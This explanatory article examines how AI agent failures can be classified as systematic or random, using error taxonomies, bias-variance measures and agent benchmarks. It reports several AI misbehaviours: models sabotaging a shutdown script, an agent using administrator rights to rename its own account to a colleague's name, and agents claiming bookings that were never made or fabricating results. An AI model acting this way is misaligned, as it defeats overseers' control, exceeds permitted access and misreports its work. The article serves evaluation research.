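# Classifying AI agent failures as systematic or random with human error taxonomies

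## Systematic error, random error and agent transcripts

Failure classification sorts a system's failures into types so that engineers can decide what to repair. Accident investigators have classified human errors for decades, and people who evaluate AI agents now classify agent failures in much the same way. An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, and it acts over many steps through tools such as a web browser or a command line. It is an open question whether the resulting types separate failures that an agent will repeat from those that happened by chance.

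Whether an error is systematic or random determines what an engineer should do next. A systematic error calls for a change to the model, the prompt or the tools. For a random error, it usually takes less work to run the agent again, take a vote among several runs or add a check on the result. The wrong remedy can make matters worse. If an agent answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 30% of runs, independently from run to run, a majority vote among three runs lowers the error rate to 21.6%. If the agent is wrong in 70% of runs, the same vote raises the error rate to 78.4%. An engineer who rewrites a prompt after a random failure may wrongly credit the rewrite, because the next run will probably succeed regardless.

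Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, and a transcript is the full record of that run, made up of messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results. The transcript is distinct from the outcome. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In a long-horizon task, the outcome depends on keeping track of state over many dependent steps, so a wrong file path early on can spoil work done much later.

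### Two riflemen

A single failed transcript is a poor guide to whether the failure will come back, because it records only one run. *Using constant error and variable error*, by Schmidt, Lee and colleagues, reprints a 1951 passage in which the human-factors researcher Alphonse Chapanis explains the underlying distinction with two riflemen. Rifleman A's shots scatter widely around the bullseye, while rifleman B's land in a tight group well away from it. Constant error is the distance from the centre of the target to the average position of the shots, and variable error is the spread of the shots around that average. Statisticians call these bias and variance. Chapanis judged B much the better shot, despite appearances, because a simple adjustment of the sights would move B's whole group onto the centre, and no adjustment would do the same for A.

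The correction works because B's error has the same size and direction every time, so an adjustment based on past shots also fits the next one. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) similarly defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and notes that a correction can compensate for it once it is known. Random error is the component that varies unpredictably.

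However, B is the better shot only after somebody has adjusted the sights. Strohm (2013), in *An Introduction to the Sources of Delivery Error for Direct-Fire Ballistic Projectiles*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, points out that a scattered group centred on the bullseye will occasionally hit it, while a tight group far off centre almost never will. Similarly, retries help an agent that fails now and then but not one that fails for a constant reason. Adjusting the sights also takes several shots, because a single bullet hole off centre could have come from either rifleman. To zero a rifle, the shooter fires at a target at a known range and moves the sights until the centre of the group is close enough to the intended point. Strohm counts the small number of rounds used in this procedure as another source of error.

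The claim that systematic errors are easier to correct than random ones holds less strongly for agents than for rifles. A rifle's sights can be adjusted with a pair of screws, but nobody has a comparable way to change one agent behaviour without affecting others. Anthropic describes teams caught in loops where fixing one failure creates others. Still, a constant error gives developers something definite to look for and change, as it does with rifles.

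### What functional safety means by the same words

Engineers who design safety-related control systems use "systematic" and "random" in another sense, defined in their general standard, IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the two definitions. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. The 2014 entry for *systematic failure* in Electropedia, the commission's online vocabulary, has the same wording. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, a former chair of the commission's working group on functional safety attributes random failures to wear and tear and systematic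 failures to errors in specification and design.

Ladkin warns that "random" here means "that your kit breaks", not what statisticians mean by it. Any other failure of a safety-related system counts as systematic, including every software fault. According to the standard's notes, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones. They can also trigger a systematic failure by simulating its cause, and maintenance without a design change usually doesn't remove that cause.

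The two meanings differ when applied to sampled model output. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software around it normally draws each token at random from probabilities that the model computes. Two runs from the same prompt can diverge at an early token and end with quite different results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this variation as inherent in agents and separately measures whether repeated runs agree in outcome, actions and cost.

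Suppose an agent fails four out of ten runs on the same task. Under IEC 61508 the failure is systematic, because no component has worn out. In Chapanis's terms there is variable error, because the outcome varied while the task and the agent stayed the same. A tester can estimate the agent's failure rate by running it more times, although the standard's notes allow such estimates only for hardware wear and not for systematic failures. The standard's view of how to fix systematic failures still applies, since the rate will change only if someone modifies the model, the prompt, the sampling settings or the checks around them.

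A related document, ISO/TR 12489, covers reliability modelling for safety systems and fits agents a little better. According to the extract in *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon, systematic failures occur with probability 1 when certain conditions are met, while inattention, stress and tiredness are listed under random failure. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, reproduces the scheme, which classes an omission in routine operation as random and errors caused by a lack of training or a faulty procedure as systematic. Reliability engineers have therefore already accepted that a human failure can be random without any hardware wearing out. A failure rate of 40% on a fixed task is still hard to classify, because the scheme treats a failure as systematic only if it is certain to occur under given conditions.

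The definitions above come from the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Systematic under which conditions

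A failure can be classified as systematic or random only relative to stated conditions, so stating them clears up much of the confusion. A systematic error recurs when the stated conditions recur. Random error is the variation in outcome that remains while those conditions stay fixed.

NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, measurement guidance from the US standards institute, says that a "random" component of uncertainty may become "systematic", and the reverse, when someone uses the corresponding quantity in a different way. In rifle shooting, Strohm identifies a group of errors that stay constant within one occasion but vary between occasions. They fall between the errors that never change for a weapon and those that change with every round. Misjudged wind is a leading example. It pushes every round the same way during one afternoon's shooting, so the shooter can aim off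 to compensate, but over a year of afternoons its effect looks like scatter.

For agents, the narrowest useful condition is the same task run again with the same agent. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long-horizon tool use, 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed outcomes across runs. In those cases, one failed transcript is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task. Failure in every run can also be misleading, because in Anthropic's experience with frontier models, a success rate of zero over many runs is most often a sign of a broken task. For example, an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench found that a task could ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests assumed a particular one. Failures caused by such a mismatch are systematic, but the proper fix is to change the task or its tests rather than the agent.

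A wider test is whether failures recur on similar tasks. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent framework that adds a lesson after each failure, and tests whether related failures still occur. A sequence of 500 tasks produced 142 verified failures. The researchers converted each failure's description and diagnosis into a vector, and counted two failures as related if their vectors' cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. Of the 142 failures, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure, and 73 resembled at least five. However, failures with similar descriptions can have different causes, and with so many later failures to compare against, some matches will arise by coincidence. The result makes it hard to treat these failures as isolated events, but it does not establish what triggers them.

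An even wider test is to give the same task to other models. If an error appears with one model and disappears with another under the same software, its source is probably the model. If it appears with every model, that suggests a problem with the task or the tools. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents that share a model tend strongly to fail together. If two such agents each fail one time in ten, they cannot be assumed to fail together only one time in a hundred, so a second agent on the same model is a doubtful check on the first. The paper also argues that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence may no longer hold when a prompt, model or tool changes. The same must apply to a claim that an error is systematic.

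Triggering conditions can also arise during a run. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that a systematic fault recurs whenever its triggering condition is present, but that if the trigger arrives at random, one can argue that the fault does too. For example, an agent might always treat an empty search result as proof that a record does not exist. Because its search queries differ from run to run and only some return nothing, a tester who reruns the task sees mixed outcomes and may attribute the failure to chance. If the tester instead makes the search return nothing on every run, the same error appears each time.

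### One error, two readings

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned the names and numbers in school-level math word problems into variables and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. In one version, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The model gpt-oss-20b, on its low reasoning setting, correctly found 84 golf balls but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

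About 82% of the model's failures on this problem occurred in versions where the fraction was 2/7, and the model repeatedly made such errors when the researchers sampled several answers to the same prompt. For prompts containing 2/7, then, the error has a pattern that an engineer can test and train against. Relative to the whole family of problems, the error is random, and it looks like chance to somebody who draws versions at random because the model answers almost all of them correctly. Two other models showed a similar concentration on other problems: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct introduced an unjustified unit conversion when a recipe ratio contained a 1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 35 × 43 wrong.

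The 82% is the share of failures that involved 2/7, not the rate at which the model fails when it sees 2/7. Suppose, for illustration, that the model failed on one version in a thousand and that 2/7 were one of twenty equally common fractions. It would then fail on only about 1.6% of the versions containing 2/7. In that case, the fraction alone would not be enough to predict the next answer, and a tester would have to hold more of the prompt constant.

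Kim and colleagues also used majority voting. As they increased the number of answers in each vote, the remaining failures became more concentrated on particular inputs. Voting had removed the incidental errors and left the repeated ones, for which the researchers instead propose extra training on the triggering inputs or specific safeguards. It is uncertain how far this applies to agents. The models were small, the problems were short, and the concentration was weaker where failures were more common. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an error rate of 2.59% on one problem, and its failures there were spread much more evenly. Agents often have much higher error rates on long-horizon tasks.

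Two people reading only the transcript of the juggling problem would probably both label the failure an arithmetic error. That label leaves out the 2/7 and provides no basis for predicting whether the error will occur on the next problem.

A label therefore has to meet two requirements to guide the choice between repair and retry. First, independent raters who read the same transcript must agree on the label more often than they would by chance, which the statistic kappa measures. Second, the label must help predict recurrence, so that under stated conditions, failures with the label recur more often, or less often, than failures without it. Raters would easily agree on "Task not completed", but that label is nearly useless for prediction. Another label might predict well when the expert who devised it applies it, but if colleagues attach it to different transcripts, only that expert can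 act on it.

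## Measuring the split with repeated runs

Separating an agent's constant error from its variable error takes several runs at the same task, just as separating a rifleman's takes several shots at the same target. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in several language models. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't consistently serve any goal. They treat consistent failure as bias and inconsistent failure as variance.

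### Squared bias plus variance

The method rests on a standard identity in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Error is the average squared distance between a result and the target. Bias is the distance from the average result to the target, like the rifleman's constant error, and variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 when every run gives the same wrong result, and 1 when the results vary but their average is on target. For a set of questions, they divide the total variance by the total error, so questions with large errors count for more.

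Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model repeatedly on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each trained model fixed and varied only what happened at test time. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they prompted each model with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three answers per set, for a total of 30 answers per question. Because the examples in the prompt differed, any effect they had on a model's answer counted as variance, even if that effect was perfectly regular.

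The main results for these benchmarks use a logarithmic measure of error, which splits into bias and variance in the same way as squared distance. Squared distance gave a similar pattern. The researchers also asked the most advanced models to give a probability for each answer option, so they could express uncertainty instead of having to guess. Another set of questions covered safety topics such as self-preservation and willingness to accept changes to training objectives.

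The test closest to agent work used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a software repository. Each model attempted every task 30 times in a simple command-line environment, with limits of 250 messages and one hour. Hägele and colleagues recorded each run as a list, with a 1 for each unit test the code passed and a 0 for each it failed. The target was all ones.

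This list holds more information than a single pass or fail. Suppose two agents each fail exactly one of a task's ten unit tests in every run. The first agent always fails the same test, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails each test equally often, so each test passes 90% of the time. Its error of 0.1 consists of 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.9. Both agents would get the same pass-or-fail score, because neither ever completes the task.

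### Longer reasoning, larger models and averaging

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. When they grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length across the benchmarks. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply for o3-mini, while for o4-mini it started higher and rose less.

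Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. Long reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the answer options than short reasoning, whichever model produces it. A run that has already gone wrong may also need more steps.

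The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. Gemma 3 also showed a rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate each step of a procedure for finding the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. In a blog post on the study, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

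The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, as theory predicts, and bias did not change. Agents can rarely use averaging directly, because an action such as sending an email or deleting a file cannot be averaged with others or easily undone.

Averaging also does not correct a wrong answer that many samples share. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) examines questions on which the majority vote among a model's own samples was wrong. The wrong samples were concentrated on one answer more than uniform guessing would produce, and this concentration was stronger in reasoning-oriented models. Some concentration is inevitable because the set includes only questions where a wrong answer won the vote. Even so, more samples from the same model would be unlikely to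 correct the answers to those questions.

The models that Hägele and colleagues tested in the summer of 2025 are now several generations old. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, used a different method to test 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 short questions 20 times each, and a language model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. However, the researchers chose clear questions that had either high stakes or an obvious answer, and the models had no tools, so the study did not retest the rise in error-incoherence over long sequences of actions.

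### One task scored pass or fail

Most agent benchmarks record only success or failure, which makes the decomposition simple. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the target is 1, then the agent's average score on one task equals its success rate on that task, p.

Suppose a run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the target is 1. A failed run has a squared error of 1 and a successful run has 0, so the average squared error is 1 − p. The average score is p, which is 1 − p below the target, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p). Squared bias and variance add up to the error, because (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = (1 − p)(1 − p + p) = 1 − p. Variance divided by error is therefore p.

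The error-incoherence of a single pass/fail task is therefore its success rate. An agent that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9, because its one failure departs from its usual behavior. An agent that never passes scores 0, and the ratio is undefined for an agent that always passes, because there is no error to divide.

For several tasks, the sums matter. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks ten times each and succeeds nine times, five times and never.

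| Task | Successes in 10 runs | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| B | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 14 | 1.60 | 1.26 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Pooled error-incoherence, 0.21 in total here, estimates how often a retry would succeed after a failure. Of the 16 failed transcripts, one comes from task A, five from B and ten from C. If we pick one of them at random, the success rate of its task is 0.21 on average. This estimate is slightly too low because each failed run counts towards its own task's success rate. Among the other nine runs of the same task, the average is 0.24.

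The total also depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. If an engineer repairs task C so that the agent always passes it, and nothing changes on A and B, error-incoherence rises from 0.21 to 0.34/0.60, or 0.57, even though the agent has improved and is no more erratic.

### Objections to the measure

Graham and colleagues found the same problem in the multiple-choice results. Using the original code, they scored invented sets of nine answers to a question with three options. A set with eight correct answers and one wrong answer had an error-incoherence of 1.000, while a set with the same wrong answer eight times and one correct answer scored 0.125. As accuracy improves, error-incoherence tends towards 1 even if the model changes its answer less often. Graham and colleagues argue that this alone could produce the reported trend with model size.

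They then applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of MMLU questions for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3:

- the spread of a model's answers, measured as entropy
- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right

All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, while error-incoherence rose for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models are more erratic on hard questions. The objection applies less to the finding about reasoning length, because accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, and a ratio that rises with accuracy should, if anything, have fallen on those questions.

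A score of 1.000 for a model that is right eight times in nine is defensible for deciding whether to retry, since another attempt will probably succeed. But it is misleading as a description of how erratic the model is.

Other critics objected to the conclusions about safety. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all its error would be incoherent, and RobertM asks why that should reassure anybody. By the same definition, a broken model that gives one answer to every question is highly coherent. Under the pass/fail formula, an agent that deletes a customer's database in one run out of a thousand has an error-incoherence of 0.999 on that task, which measures neither the damage nor whether the rate is acceptable.

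The researchers have since narrowed their term from "incoherence", in the conference listing's abstract for *The Hot Mess of AI*, to "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. According to the blog post, the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias is defined only relative to a known target, which excludes hidden or open-ended goals, and that they did not investigate the mechanisms behind the trends. They warn that bias from badly specified training objectives could come to dominate as models improve.

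However, the blog post presents the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals that models were not trained for. The results are thin evidence for this, because a model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would register as biased only on tests that gave it a chance to do so, and science questions and software repairs offer few such chances.

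Variance is also hard to interpret because it can come from unrelated causes with different remedies. Graham and colleagues note that ambiguity or indifference can lead a perfectly coherent agent to give conflicting answers. They cite an experiment in which models were told both to finish a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down, and often sabotaged the shutdown script. Other researchers later found that the behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Different runs had probably resolved an unclear instruction in different ways. The mixed outcomes alone would have suggested chance, even though the remedy was a clearer prompt.

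Agents can vary in more ways. In some runs, an agent may forget an instruction from the start of a long transcript. In others, it may skip the one lookup that would have revealed a problem. Repeating the instruction just before the critical step could prevent the first failure but would not prevent the second, even though error-incoherence can be the same for both.

### Always fail, sometimes fail, always succeed

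*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes a measure that does not rise with accuracy in this way. Its outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance to its maximum, 0.25. Tasks A, B and C above score 0.64, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.55. Fixing the agent's failure on task C leaves the average unchanged, because the agent was already consistent there. An agent that reliably fails can also score high, so the measure needs to be reported with accuracy.

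The researchers ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero. Outcomes still varied because hardware rounding and server load can alter the calculation. Outcome consistency was low for all models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Using five runs slightly overstates an agent's consistency. On a task with a true success rate of one half, the formula gives 0.20 on average instead of 0, because five results cannot split into equal numbers of successes and failures.

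A simpler approach sorts tasks by whether the agent always fails, sometimes fails or always succeeds. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee does this for 22 models and 108 Toolathlon tasks with three runs each. Of 2,286 model-task pairs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed outcomes. Lee interprets consistent failure as a lack of capability and mixed outcomes as a lack of reliability.

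The proportions are different among failed runs. Lee's counts imply 5,237 failed runs, of which 4,455 (85%) came from pairs that failed all three times. For a randomly chosen failed run, another run of the same model on the same task would succeed only about 10% of the time. The pooled error-incoherence is about 0.07 by the pass/fail formula. Most failures on this long-horizon benchmark were therefore consistent in outcome, although the pool includes weak models and possibly broken tasks.

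Lee then compared successful and failed runs within the mixed pairs, where the model and the task are the same. For each task, Lee defined the canonical set of tools as those that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's match with this set is the number of tools common to both divided by the number that appear in either. The match averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs. The difference was not detectable during the first half of a run and became clear only towards the end. After a call to a tool outside the set, the chance that the next call was also outside it rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%.

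Lee concludes that agents drift gradually away from a workable path and that this drift causes failure. If so, some random failures have no single bad step identifiable in the transcript. The causal claim is less certain than the pattern. An agent may turn to unusual tools because its run is already failing, and Lee accepts that an unobserved factor could influence both tool choice and success. In about 40% of the mixed pairs, the successful run did not match the canonical set more closely than the failed ones. Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs that match least well, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this from existing data, and nobody has yet tested the restarts in that study's setting.

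Mixed outcomes are common elsewhere too. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), where agents carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, 268 of 876 model-task pairs (30.6%) had both successes and failures over three runs. A stable average score is little assurance that any particular task will have the same outcome each time. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, ran 32 coding scenarios five times. It always passed 15, always failed one and had mixed results on 16, but its overall score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome.

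The share of unstable tasks also depends on the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results for several agents on the same 50 tasks under the same conditions. The share of tasks with varying scores ranged from 18.0% for the agent labelled GPT-Sol to 46.0% for the one labelled Sonnet.

### How many runs are enough

An agent that fails ten runs out of ten may still be able to succeed. If its true success rate were 26%, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.74^10, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, ten failures in ten runs are therefore compatible with any success rate up to about 26%. The limit is about 63% for three failures in three runs and just under 10% for 30 in 30.

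A model that solves a task 30% of the time will still fail all three runs about a third of the time, and the three-way sorting will then class it as lacking the capability. The 65.0% of pairs that always failed on Toolathlon must include some such cases. Adding runs can only move pairs from the two consistent groups into the mixed one, so the shares from studies with three, five and ten runs are not directly comparable.

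Averages over many tasks stabilize after fewer runs than results for a single task. Hägele and colleagues found that about 30 samples gave stable estimates across a benchmark but not necessarily for individual questions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six coding-agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They calculated that detecting a two-point improvement in success rate takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36. Those numbers apply to a comparison across 500 tasks, whereas an engineer with a single failed task has no other tasks to average over.

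Selecting transcripts of failed runs introduces its own bias. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tasks with a recorded failure tended to go better when rerun, and tasks with a recorded success tended to go worse. These shifts almost cancelled in the overall average. For Sonnet, close to a quarter of the variation in recorded scores depended on which run the benchmark had saved. An engineer who collects failures from a single pass through a benchmark can expect some of them to disappear on a rerun, even if the agent hasn't changed.

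### Ten identical failures and ten different ones

Suppose two agents each fail the same task in all ten runs. One writes its results to the wrong folder every time. The other makes a different error in each run, such as misreading a date, forgetting an attachment or using the wrong customer number. Both have a success rate of 0, an error-incoherence of 0 and an outcome consistency of 1. Correcting the folder would repair the first agent, but a similar correction to the second would remove only one of its ten errors.

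Random errors alone can make an agent seem unable to do a task. If a task has 20 steps and the agent has an independent 15% chance of a fatal slip at each, with no recovery, it will succeed in only about 4% of runs. There is then about a two in three chance that ten runs will all fail, which would make the failure look systematic even though each slip is random. A systematic error can also look random if an agent misreads empty search results the same way every time but encounters them only in some runs.

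Evidence from agents suggests that repeated failures are often only partly alike. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compares pairs of runs on the same task. On one of its consistency scores, pairs of successful runs averaged 0.95 and pairs of failed runs averaged 0.40. The paper concludes that agreement between runs is ambiguous unless one also considers how each run failed.

The Toolathlon data in *Capable but Unreliable* also cast doubt on the idea that an agent that fails every run must be following the same wrong path each time. The match with the canonical tools was nearly constant across the three runs in only 25.4% of the pairs that always failed, compared with 23.1% of the mixed pairs. This comparison is coarse, since two runs can match the canonical set equally well with different tools.

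*AeroCopilotBench* measures how often a model that left out a required step in a failed run carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs of the same task. This share ranged from 44.4% to 89.2% of the missing steps across models, and was above half for 10 of the 12. Many of these omissions therefore look like steps that the model could carry out but forgot, so an instruction explaining the step might add little. Steps that a model left out of all three runs are more likely to reflect a gap in its knowledge or its instructions.

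Separating these groups required a description of what went wrong in each run, as well as the success rate. The same is true of the two agents that failed ten times. With a label for each failure, an evaluator can count how often "wrong folder" recurs across ten runs, and can later look for it on a sibling task, which keeps the suspected trigger and changes everything else. If raters describe the same error in different words, a repeated failure will look like several unrelated ones. Raters also need to label the same error in each run, because a long transcript may contain many errors, most of which did not decide the outcome.

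## Finding the error in a long transcript

A failed transcript often contains many more errors than the one an engineer needs to repair. In 44 failed transcripts from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents, *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found 295 points at which an agent made no progress towards a correct outcome. Errors are also common in successful runs. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of their successful runs. Someone therefore has to decide which event to classify, and the rule they use affects the label.

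### The renamed account

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in a simulated software company, with internal websites, a chat program and colleagues played by a language model. One task requires the agent to message a colleague named Alex Turner in the chat program and ask where a code repository is kept. Once it has the address, it must clone the code and get a server running. Xu and colleagues mention an agent that could not find the right person in the chat and renamed another user to that person's name. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports, from the released transcript, that the agent, which ran on Amazon Nova Pro, had renamed its own account instead.

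The agent had administrator rights in the chat. Its second browser action opened the user administration page, and seven actions later it had changed its own name and username to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two users with that name. It then guessed an address for the repository and another for a wiki, and ran two web searches, but none of these worked. Next it opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". For the remaining 81 turns, it answered every prompt to continue by reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not cloned anything or restored the account's name.

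The origin is the point where the error entered. Wang and colleagues place it at the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. The error propagated when the agent messaged the wrong colleague, Mike Chen, and believed it had asked Alex Turner. The symptom, where the failure became visible, is the 81 turns of waiting. The directory showed two Alex Turners and the conversation header showed Mike Chen's name, and the agent could have stopped earlier if it had acted on either. The connection between the rename and the message is the least certain part of this account, because the agent might have messaged Mike Chen anyway.

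### Rules for choosing the error

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) defines a failure as the first unsuccessful subtask. It derives the subtasks from the tool calls that a correct solution needs. For example, a request to change tomorrow's flight to the cheapest option has four subtasks: retrieve the customer's profile, retrieve the reservations, find the cheapest flight and modify the reservation. If a tool call also involves a judgment, *Aegis* splits it in two, so misjudging whether the airline's rules allow a change counts separately from making the change incorrectly. It ignores errors that the agent corrects if they don't affect the outcome.

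Song and colleagues applied this rule to 142 failed tasks. They argue that a single label for a whole task, such as "incorrect information retrieval", doesn't tell an engineer what to improve, because the agent may have misread a tool's response, failed to fetch some data or misunderstood the task. Their rule requires a known correct solution, which benchmarks supply but everyday work often lacks. It is also poorly suited to harmful actions that no correct solution includes, such as renaming an account.

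Barke and colleagues' annotators first mark every failure in a transcript, including those the agent recovers from. They then find the earliest failure in the causal chain that the agent does not recover from, and label the transcript by that failure alone.

A third rule is to find the decisive step, the one whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to label Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. To test a mistake, the annotator imagines the failed run with the earlier steps unchanged, the mistake corrected and the later actions adjusted to fit. The mistake is decisive if this imagined run succeeds. If several mistakes qualify, the annotator chooses the earliest.

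Taken literally, this definition would nearly always select the earliest mistake. If every later action may be adjusted until it is correct, correcting almost any mistake would save the run, including one the agents had already repaired. In practice, Zhang and colleagues' three experts looked for the most serious mistakes, and they describe severity as sometimes subjective. The experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them before discussion.

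Other researchers define the step by its consequences. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) requires the error to put the system in a state that inevitably leads to failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Inevitability is hard to establish when an agent's output is sampled, because the agent might recover in another continuation from the same state. Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean only that they saw no recovery in that run.

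Two annotations of one Magentic-One transcript place the error at different steps. The Who&When annotation marks step 3, where the web-browsing agent could not reliably open the documents it needed. Barke and colleagues point out that the orchestrator recovered by handing the work to a file-handling agent. They mark step 33, where that agent tried to read a PDF from a path that did not exist, after saving it somewhere else. They label the earlier trouble a failure to follow instructions or the plan, and step 33 an invention of new information. An engineer who relied on the first annotation would work on web access, while one who relied on the second would make the agent check that a file exists.

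Wang and colleagues' origin is the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. It may lie in a plan or a task description, before any action has visibly failed. Applied to the renamed account, the rules would probably select the following events:

| Rule | Event selected | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| First failed subtask (Song and colleagues) | Failure to contact Alex Turner | Make colleagues easier to find in the chat |
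| Earliest uncorrected error (Barke and colleagues) | The rename, which the agent never undid | Forbid changes to the user directory |
| Decisive step (Zhang and colleagues) | The rename if read literally; the message to Mike Chen if the annotator looks for the most serious mistake | Forbid changes to the directory, or check the recipient before sending |
| Origin (Wang and colleagues) | The decision to rename an account | Forbid changes to the user directory |
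| Symptom | 81 turns of waiting | Stop or ask for help after several identical turns |

A limit on identical turns would have ended this run sooner, but the agent would still not have had the repository. Only raters who chose the rename as the error must then decide which type of human error it is.

### How early errors enter

Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from MAD, another public set of multi-agent transcripts. For each run they recorded the error's origin, the steps through which it spread, any evidence against it, any response and the symptom. The median origin came 18% of the way through the run. The symptom followed a median of 5.5 steps later, or 67% of the run, and in one case 126 steps later. The most common origins were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabricated facts or results (26%). In another 11%, an agent misread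 or dropped an observation.

In the 88 Who&When runs, the origin matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 cases, was earlier in 37 and was later in 11. When it was earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. When it was later, the human label had mostly marked a real error that the agents later repaired.

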